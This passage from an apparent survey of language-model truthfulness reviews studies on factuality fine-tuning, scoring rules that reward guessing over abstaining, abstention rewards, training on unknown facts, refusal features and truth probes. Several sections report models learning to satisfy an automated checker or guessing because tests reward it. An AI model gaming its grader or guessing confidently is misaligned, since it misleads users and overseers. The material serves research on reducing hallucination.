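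Besides the biographies, they used questions about common medical conditions, with 150 conditions for training and 50 for testing. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, Tian and colleagues counted these claims per answer, using the Wikipedia-based checker:

| Training | Biographies: right / wrong claims | Share right | Medical answers: right / wrong claims | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
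| Llama-2-Chat (general human preferences) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Pairs marked by Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Pairs marked by model confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

Training on the pairs marked using Wikipedia led the model to make fewer wrong claims and more right ones. Training on the pairs marked using confidence also reduced wrong claims, but it slightly reduced right ones too. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on ordinary human preferences, was no more accurate about medicine than the model with supervised fine-tuning only. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the finding that general preferences carry little information about truth.

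The same automated checker marked the training pairs and scored the results, so the models might simply have learned to satisfy it. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check answers against Wikipedia, using answers from their models built on Llama-1, the predecessor of Llama-2. The people found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical answers. The automated checker's scores rose from 67% to 92% for biographies and from 53% to 81% for medical answers. The improvement is real, but the checker scored biographies too high and medical answers too low. It also overstated the medical gain, which was about 27 percentage points by its scores and 18 by the human ones.

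Even these pairs separate true from false only roughly. The program compares whole biographies, so if one with eight supported claims out of ten beats one with six, training also favours the winner's two unsupported claims. Support from Wikipedia also doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, and a true detail that Wikipedia leaves out counts against the biography that mentions it. The confidence marker has a worse flaw. If 18 of a base model's 20 answers state that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the myth gets a score of 90%, and training will push the model to repeat it.

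The training changed the style of the answers as well as their accuracy. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models trained on Wikipedia-marked pairs with the models that had only supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated the models trained on pairs as less conversational in 77.5% of 40 cases for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 cases for Llama-2, although nobody had marked the pairs for tone. Plain, direct biographies may have been more accurate on average in the training sample, in which case the pairs rewarded a plain tone along with accuracy.

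### When a guess pays

A biographer who is unsure of a date can leave it out, but someone who asks a model for a single date wants either the date or an admission that the model doesn't know it. The scoring therefore has to set the value of "I don't know" relative to a wrong answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

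$$p - (1-p)L$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Moving the terms around gives $p(1+L) > L$, or

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the confidence above which guessing raises the expected score. For the exam student who lost half a mark for a wrong answer, this threshold was one third, which is higher than the one-in-four chance that a blind guess is right.

| Cost of a wrong answer, $L$ | Answer when confidence is above | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence |
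|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a blank earns none. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, even a wild guess is better than a blank. If the penalty is 3 points, a student should answer only when she is more than 75% sure. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, which proposes this kind of scoring, lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Examiners can get the same effect without negative marks by giving partial credit for a blank. If a blank earns three quarters of a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, the threshold is again 75%.

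### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses this rule to explain why models still make things up after fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of language models. Nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably score a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some made-up facts can score a 5 or 6.

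On a test that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes, because it always scores zero and some answer always has a chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. Model A says when it is unsure and never makes anything up. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure, and it scores higher on nearly every test in the field. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guessing, and that the main tests should be scored differently.

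A test is not training data, so it is less obvious how its scores affect the model. In OpenAI's plain-language summary, Kalai and colleagues grant that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their effect on the scores, so the pressure to guess reaches the model through many small decisions. That is plausible, but it is a claim about companies' incentives, and the evidence for it is indirect. The argument is stronger where the training reward itself works like such a test. If a script gives 1 for the correct sum of the primes below 20 and 0 otherwise, an honest "I don't know" and a wrong number both get 0.

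In April 2026 the same four researchers published a revised version in *Nature*, and added experiments. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

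On accuracy alone, o4-mini is better. Per hundred questions, it gives 4.6 more right answers but also 56 more wrong ones, or about 12 extra errors for each extra right answer. It therefore scores higher overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a twelfth of the credit for a right one.

They then added the scoring rule to the question, a format they call an open rubric. When told there was no penalty and no reason to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini gained roughly 6 points of accuracy by guessing on the roughly 62% of questions it had previously left unanswered. Only about one in eleven of those guesses was right, so its earlier abstentions had mostly been sensible.

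Their main experiment shows how scoring by accuracy can discourage developers from using a method that reduces errors. The method has a model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. It lowered the accuracy of all four models tested, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini falling from 71% to 61% and Grok from 49% to 36%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the same outputs scored higher with the method than without it, rising from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini and from 0.02 to 0.21 for Grok. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

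One of their results also limits how much scoring can explain. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so each would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the stakes made it abstain more often, but not often enough. To follow the rule, a model needs a fairly accurate estimate of its chance of being right, and these models either lacked one or didn't act on it.

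Kalai and colleagues mention other limits. Users rarely state a penalty in their questions, so a test that states one is less like real use. The harm from an error also varies: a made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up meaning for an acronym. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves no place for "I would guess 1951", which may be the most useful reply. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they give no numbers, so a developer who writes a reward has to choose a threshold.

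### A reward for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with *TruthRL*, a reinforcement learning method first released in September 2025 that gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

In this training method, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. Under the binary reward both get −1, so training favours neither. With three reward levels the abstention gets 0 and the wrong answer −1, so training favours the abstention. In general, the average three-level reward of a group is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size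 of the group. An abstention is therefore above average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This is the same 50% threshold, with the model's chance of being right estimated from its attempts in the group.

Wei and colleagues trained on questions from CRAG, a test in which the model gets retrieved documents to help it answer. They also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $a$, a guess pays when $p$ is above $(1+a)/2$. The results for Llama 3.1 8B can therefore be set out by threshold (the binary reward is the case where $a$ is −1):

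| Reward for abstaining | Guess pays above | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 (binary reward) | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

As the threshold rises, the model abstains more and makes fewer mistakes, as the rule predicts. The size of the changes also fits fairly well. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% should make the model abstain on questions where its chance of being right is between those values. It abstained on another 9.7% of questions, and right answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6, so about 63% of the dropped answers would have been right. The match is poorer between the 25% and 50% thresholds, where only about 13% of the dropped answers would have been right. However, these are separate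 training runs, so a single step shouldn't be given too much weight.

The model trained with the binary reward gave the most right answers and almost never abstained. At least for a model that learns from such a reward, this is direct evidence for a part of Kalai and colleagues' argument that their own work supported only indirectly. The binary and three-level rewards differed most on the questions that almost no method got right. The model with the binary reward answered nearly all of these wrongly, while the model with three reward levels answered 15.5% of them wrongly and abstained on the rest.

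The reward also affected more than one set of questions. Averaged over CRAG and three question sets not used in training, the rate of wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%, while the rate of right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model abstained on only 2.7% of them and made fewer mistakes than before.

All of this depends on how answers are judged. In the main experiments, a language model judged them. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule-based checker, the model ended up abstaining on about 96% of questions and got none right. The guessing rule suggests why. A checker that doesn't recognise a right answer in unexpected wording scores it −1, so the model's apparent chance of success drops below 50% even on questions it can answer, and abstaining becomes the best choice. A judge that is too lenient would have the opposite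 effect. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model judges sometimes accept wrong answers, particularly long ones, even in mathematics.

Training with the right numbers therefore comes close to satisfying premise 1 on questions where a judge can recognise the right answer. The fixed pairs in ordinary preference data helped much less. Wei and colleagues also trained the same model with direct preference optimisation, and it still gave wrong answers to 43.7% of the CRAG questions, about as many as with no extra training. They attribute this to the fixed dataset, which doesn't adapt as the model changes.

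### Political lean in truth datasets

Datasets that researchers built to contain only truths and falsehoods might give the cleanest signal. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on such datasets and then checked how the models scored political statements. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning tends to move language models to the political left, but ordinary preference data mix several goals, so nobody could tell which goal caused the shift.

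Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models of three sizes to score the true statement in a pair above the false one. They made these pairs from TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, FEVER's claims based on Wikipedia, SciQ's science questions, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for them. They then tested the models on 13,855 pairs of political statements on the same topic, one leaning left and one leaning right, which GPT-3.5 had written to be similar in length and style.

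The truth-trained reward models gave left-leaning statements a higher average score than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of four datasets and three model sizes. Larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strongest on labour unions, but the models favoured right-leaning statements on the death penalty and taxation. Reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

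The researchers tested two explanations for the models' left lean. The first was that the datasets might contain political content. They searched for it with keywords and checked a sample with GPT-3.5, found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets, and removed it before training. The second was that the true statements might share a stylistic feature with left-leaning ones, such as how often they contain "not". To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that uses only three-word sequences. It showed the same lean on the generated facts, so style may explain the result there, but on the other three datasets its scores had no clear relation to those of the neural models. The researchers leave the cause open.

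The scores don't show which political side is right, because most of the test statements express values as well as facts, a language model wrote them, and the topics reflect American politics. Fulay and colleagues also tested only reward models, and did not fine-tune a language model against them. But each reward model had consistent political preferences after training on pairs with hardly any politics in them. Some feature that it had learned from true and false statements, or already had from pre-training, carried over to questions for which the dataset had no labels. Fulay and colleagues say that their models may have learned artefacts of the datasets instead of truth and falsehood.

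### Two rules that fit the same pairs

This can happen even if every label is correct. Suppose that a developer builds a dataset of preference pairs about popular myths. Each prompt asks whether some widely believed claim is true, the preferred answer denies the claim and explains the error, and the rejected answer repeats it. Every preferred answer is true and every rejected answer is false, so the data satisfy premise 1 completely. But a model could fit them by learning either of two rules:

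| Question | "Say what is true" | "Deny what sounds like a myth" |
|---|---|---|
| Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis? | No | No |
| Do goldfish forget everything after a few seconds? | No | No |
| Do people use only 10% of their brains? | No | No |
| Do wombats produce cube-shaped droppings? | Yes | No |

The first three questions are typical of the training pairs. The wombat question isn't in the training pairs, and it is the first on which the rules disagree. Wombats do produce cube-shaped droppings, so a model that had learned to say what is true, and knew this fact, would say yes. A model that had learned to deny what sounds like a myth would say no, and would probably add a confident explanation of how the story arose.

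Training on these pairs can't distinguish the two rules, because the loss on a pair depends only on how far training has moved the probability of each answer, and both rules move the probabilities in the same way. More pairs of the same kind don't help. Suppose each rule predicts the preferred answer in a myth pair with 95% confidence. For someone inferring which rule produced the data, each new pair multiplies the odds between the rules by 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the odds are unchanged after 13,000 pairs. A single wombat pair, on which the rules disagree, multiplies the odds in favour of truth by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and two multiply them by 361. Gradient descent doesn't calculate odds, but myth pairs don't push it towards one rule over the other either, so the model ends up with whichever rule was easier to build from what it learned in pre-training.

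TruthfulQA has a similar weakness, both as a source of training pairs and as a test, because the common answers to its questions are wrong. A model could do well on many of the questions by denying whatever sounded like a popular belief. A higher score after fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence of truthfulness than it looks, and developers should also check the model on strange but true facts.

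Adding such facts to the training pairs easily excludes the myth rule, but other rules are harder to exclude. In the biography data of Tian and colleagues, the rule "say what Wikipedia supports" fits every pair that the checker marked correctly. Where Wikipedia is wrong or leaves something out, the rule fits the marks better than "say what is true" does. More pairs from the same checker cannot favour truth over this rule, because the checker's errors count as evidence for it. The same problem affects any method of marking answers. With human comparison, for example, the rule is "say what the rater would accept".

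Mixing sources of training labels should help separate true answers from false ones. If some labels come from Wikipedia, some from scripts that check arithmetic and some from experts with time to look things up, a rule that reproduces the errors of all three has to handle each source separately. "Say what is true" is a simpler rule that matches most of the same labels. Whether the model learns the simpler rule depends on whether it has some way to represent truth, because it can't learn to favour a difference that it doesn't represent.

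## Training on answers the model does not know

A model can have some way to represent truth and still know nothing about a particular question. For example, a fine-tuning dataset might pair the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the correct answer, Hubbard County, in Minnesota. A model that learned nothing about Benedict in pre-training, and guesses Louisiana, New Mexico or Texas, has no more reason to say Hubbard County than any other place. Fine-tuning on this example makes "Hubbard County" more probable, which rewards the model for stating something it has no grounds for. Several researchers, including the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, suggested that such examples teach models to hallucinate even if every answer in the data is true.

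### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on Google's PaLM 2-S. They first had to find out what the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and for each set they recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, or 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

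| Group | Right answers from the model | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

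Gekhman and colleagues built fine-tuning datasets of equal size with different shares of facts the model did not know. They tested the fine-tuned models on other facts, so a right answer had to come from pre-training.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and the more unknown facts the data contained, the worse it did on the test. A simple formula fits the results well. If $K$ is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $U$ is the same for unknown facts, then

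$$\text{accuracy in \%} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

By this formula, a model that has learned a dataset of known facts gets about 44% of the test questions right, and one that has learned an even mixture of known and unknown facts gets about 36%. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training data, though by less than half as much, so learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at saying who founded a company.

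The models also got worse at questions they could answer before fine-tuning. One model trained only on unknown facts got 95.6% of the highly known test questions right when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026, *MoRFI*) repeated the main experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B and found the same pattern, so it isn't specific to PaLM.

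Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown half of a mixed dataset with "I don't know". They reported accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer, which rose from 43.0% to 61.8% with early stopping. As shares of all test questions, their results are:

| Label on unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
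| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the model trained on the relabelled data gave 6.7 fewer right answers and 34.6 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. Long training no longer increased the errors.

### The blind guess

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for why the labels on some unfamiliar questions change a model's answers to others. When a model can't work out the answer to a training question, it can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to be. It then gives this "blind guess" whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

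Suppose the unfamiliar questions in a multiple-choice dataset have B as the right answer half the time and C the other half. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four options has an average loss of 1.386 on these questions. If it learns to put 50% on B and 50% on C, its loss falls to 0.693, although it still doesn't know any of the answers.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a dataset like this, made from a set of exam questions called MMLU, with the answers to the familiar questions spread evenly over A to D. On familiar test questions the model favoured the right letter, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards half B and half C. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were also spread evenly, the model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter instead.

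They then trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained on the true answer to every question. For the second, "I don't know" replaced the answer to each unfamiliar question. For the third, "I don't know" replaced the same number of answers, chosen at random. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers, and the second said "I don't know" more often. The third also learned to say "I don't know", but how often it did so did not depend on how familiar the question was. So to teach a model to say "I don't know" when a question is unfamiliar, the examples have to be on questions that this particular model can't answer.

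Reinforcement learning gave similar results. When the reward was 2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When the reward for an abstention was 0 instead, which makes a guess worthwhile only above 60% confidence, the model abstained on those questions.

Reward models also guess when they can't tell whether a claim is true. Kang and colleagues trained one to score biographies and plot summaries, using texts written by GPT-3.5. Many of these texts contained true claims that the reward model, built on the smaller Llama 2 7B, could not check. It scored texts on unfamiliar subjects far too high, and a language model trained against such scores gets rewarded for inventing details. They then trained a second reward model on texts written by Llama 2 7B itself. Most of Llama 2 7B's claims about subjects it didn't know were false,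 so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims lower scores.

| Training of the language model | True claims, biographies | True claims, plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, GPT-3.5 texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, Llama 2's own texts | 64% | 80% |

When Kang and colleagues asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the more cautious reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and still slightly wrong, but much closer. The same automatic checker supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the true gains may differ somewhat from the measured ones, as they did for Tian and colleagues.

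### A bad habit or lost knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues explained their results as a habit the model learns: training on unsupported answers teaches it to give more of them. But a model that starts getting a question wrong may instead have lost the fact. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this second explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then checked whether it could still answer questions about other facts it had known well.

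| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| The same, updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| The same, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between words, prevented most of the damage, but the model learned the question format and almost none of the new facts. Self-distillation let the model learn the new facts while keeping nearly all of the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy. They then trained on everything, with an added penalty whenever the model's next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell about 2 points from its peak with the penalty,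 compared with 15 points without it. Self-distillation had similar benefits in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and in a more realistic test with 15,000 general instructions, where it did not make the answers less useful.

To find out why the model forgets, Kaplan and colleagues taught it the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both sets completely, but its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million place-like names and by at most 4 points after it learned a million identifiers. For names that were partly place-like and partly random, the loss of accuracy grew steadily as the model's internal representations of the names became more similar to those of real cities.

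Their explanation is that the model stores a fact as a link from its representation of the subject to the answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes similar subjects, such as Milan, towards Greece. An identifier does not resemble any real city, so learning its country has little effect on other facts.

This is strong evidence against habit as the explanation for the lost answers, because both sets of invented places gave the model equal practice in answering without prior knowledge. But the test only included questions the model had been able to answer, so it couldn't show whether the model had also become more likely to answer questions it knew nothing about. Kang and colleagues measured this and found that it can happen. Fine-tuning on unknown facts can therefore both damage what the model knows and teach it to answer when it knows nothing. Self-distillation largely prevents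 the first harm, but nobody has shown that it prevents the second.

Some of the lost facts may still be in the model. Dimakopoulos and colleagues found directions in its internal activations that changed steadily as the share of unknown facts in training rose. They shifted the activations of a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned only on unknown facts along one such direction, and its accuracy rose from 17.8% to 23.8%, compared with 33.3% for a model trained only on known facts. Across the three models they tested, the model trained on known facts also got 72–87% of the recovered answers right, which suggests that fine-tuning had disrupted access to those facts without erasing them. The evidence is indirect, since the shifts that worked best moved the activations well past their levels in the model trained on known facts. If this explanation is right, a model can make a false statement about something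 it still has stored, which makes it hard to say whether the model is being honest.

### A default of not answering

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether a fine-tuned model answers a question. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, and looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to recognisable concepts.

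They asked about Michael Batkin, whose name the model doesn't know. When they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with no chat formatting, so that it behaved like a base model, it continued with pickleball. When they asked the same thing as a user's question in a chat, it apologised and said that it couldn't find a record of him. The tracing suggested the following mechanism:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
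2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the default.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups and let the model say basketball.

The researchers then activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, and the model named apparently random sports, including chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical".

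The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, it replied that it couldn't name any. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, although the model didn't know an answer. Suppressing these features strongly enough made it decline to answer. So the model had partly learned to rely on whether it recognises the person instead of whether it knows the fact.

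This evidence is limited because the researchers needed unusually strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. They also say their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes.

Other work suggests that models already distinguish known from unknown names before fine-tuning. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found features in Google's Gemma 2 that respond to recognisable names and others that respond to unfamiliar ones, such as "Michael Joordan" or the film title "20 Angry Men". The tool they used to find these features was trained on the base model, but the features also affected the fine-tuned chat model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter version made it decline almost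 every question in their test, including those about players, films, songs and cities. Fine-tuning seems to have linked these existing features to the new behaviour of declining.

Not every model declines by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions. It never declined any of the 296 about matters from before its training data ended, answering 140 correctly and 156 incorrectly. When asked who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong actor. It declined 147 times, always on questions about later events, nearly all of which mentioned a year. The model seems to have learned to decline when it sees a recent date, which is an even cruder sign that it doesn't know the answer than an unfamiliar name.

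### Desired for which model

These experiments suggest that, to teach honesty, labels have to depend on what the model knows. If one model knows where Benedict is and another doesn't, the desired answer is "Hubbard County" for the first and "I don't know" for the second. A dataset written once and used to train many models can't give each one the right label. Answers copied from a stronger model, such as the millions that other models wrote for Olmo 3, have the same problem unless the developers check which of them the new model could have given.

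According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta checked what Llama 3 knew by having it write questions about passages from its pre-training data and answer each one several times. Meta then scored the answers. If they were consistently informative but wrong, Meta trained the model to decline that question. The stated aim was for the model to "know what it knows" rather than to give it new knowledge.

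Developers can also use the model's confidence to decide which questions to label "I don't know", without checking any answers. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that, on six models, this worked about as well as using correctness labels. Training on the same hard questions without teaching the models to abstain did not reduce hallucinations. However, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) found that giving extra weight to facts the model barely knew made it express uncertainty even about questions it could answer.

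Like the confidence scores that Tian and colleagues used, this method fails when a model is sure of something false, and here honesty and truthfulness require different labels:

| What the model has on a question | Truthful answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| No answer | Right answer | "I don't know" |
| A wrong answer, held with confidence | Right answer | The wrong answer |

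No developer would train a model to repeat the wrong answer in the last row. Marking the right answer as desired is reasonable there because it corrects the model's picture of the world. A true label does the most harm in the middle row. The developer can avoid this by using "I don't know" as the label, or by teaching the fact thoroughly enough that the model knows it afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues show that such teaching is possible without much damage to the model's other knowledge.

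Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification if fine-tuning is to teach honesty. Training should mark a true answer as desired only when the model has grounds for it or will acquire them, and should otherwise mark abstaining as desired. Even with these labels, the model can learn to rely on a proxy for whether it knows the answer, such as a familiar name or a recent date. To avoid that, the training data would need some questions about famous people where the model doesn't know the answer, and some about obscure people where it does.

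## Whether models represent truth internally

Training can teach a model to favour true answers only if the model's internal states differ between true and false answers. Premise 2 is that they do. Shanahan rejects this for a bare model, arguing that such a model only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that he confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, yet people track the truth about many things. A text predictor might do so too, and researchers can look for signs of this in its internal states.

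### How a probe works

Inside a model, each token has an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Information moves only forwards through the text, so in "Tripoli is a city in Libya" the vector for the last word can draw on the whole sentence. If the model works out whether the sentence is true, the result may show up there. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier that they train in four steps:

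1. Collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, about half of them true.
2. Feed each statement to the model and record the vector for the last token at one chosen layer.
3. Train the probe to predict "true" or "false" from the vector alone, without the text.
4. Test the probe on new statements, ideally about another subject.

Most probes are linear. If $h$ is the activation vector, the probe learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and gives the statement a probability of being true:

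$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function that reward models use, and $w \cdot h$ means multiplying the matching numbers in $w$ and $h$ and adding up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, called a truth direction, and moving an activation along it raises the probe's score.

A simpler way to find a truth direction is to average the vectors of the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The truth direction is then (2, −1). A new statement at (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. This is closer to the true average's score of 5 than to the false average's score of 0, so the method classifies the new statement as true.

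Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. A probe with an AUROC near 0 ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, so reversing its ranking would give an AUROC near 1.

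Researchers can also use a truth direction for steering. While the model processes a text, they add a multiple of the direction to its activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

They then check whether the answers change, and whether a random direction of the same length changes them as much.

These methods can support three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that truth can be decoded from the model's activations, and a good probe is evidence for this. The second is that the model uses what the probe decodes, and testing this requires an intervention such as steering. The third is that fine-tuning makes the model's answers depend on what the probe decodes, and testing this requires comparing the model before and after fine-tuning.

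### Two early methods and the word "not"

In 2023 the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained each probe on five of the subjects and tested it on the sixth, with fairly impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30b and also got good results. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges cover three layers of the model:

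| Statements in the test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81–83% right | 72–77% right |
| Negated, after training on the original kind only | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after adding the original versions and other negated statements to the training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the training statements, such as whether "the earth" and "orbits the sun" belong together. Adding "not" to a statement reverses that correlation.

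The other method, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022, needs no labels. It takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat" and trains a probe so that its two probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$, behave like those of a statement and its negation. The loss on a pair is

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, slightly higher than those of the models' own answers.

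But a probe can reach a low loss by detecting the word "not". If it gives 0.97 to every sentence without a negation and 0.03 to every negated one, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.0009, although the probe is wrong about half the time. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method, including the rescaling, to LLaMA 30b, the probes had very low losses and accuracies of 50 to 57%. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for negated ones.

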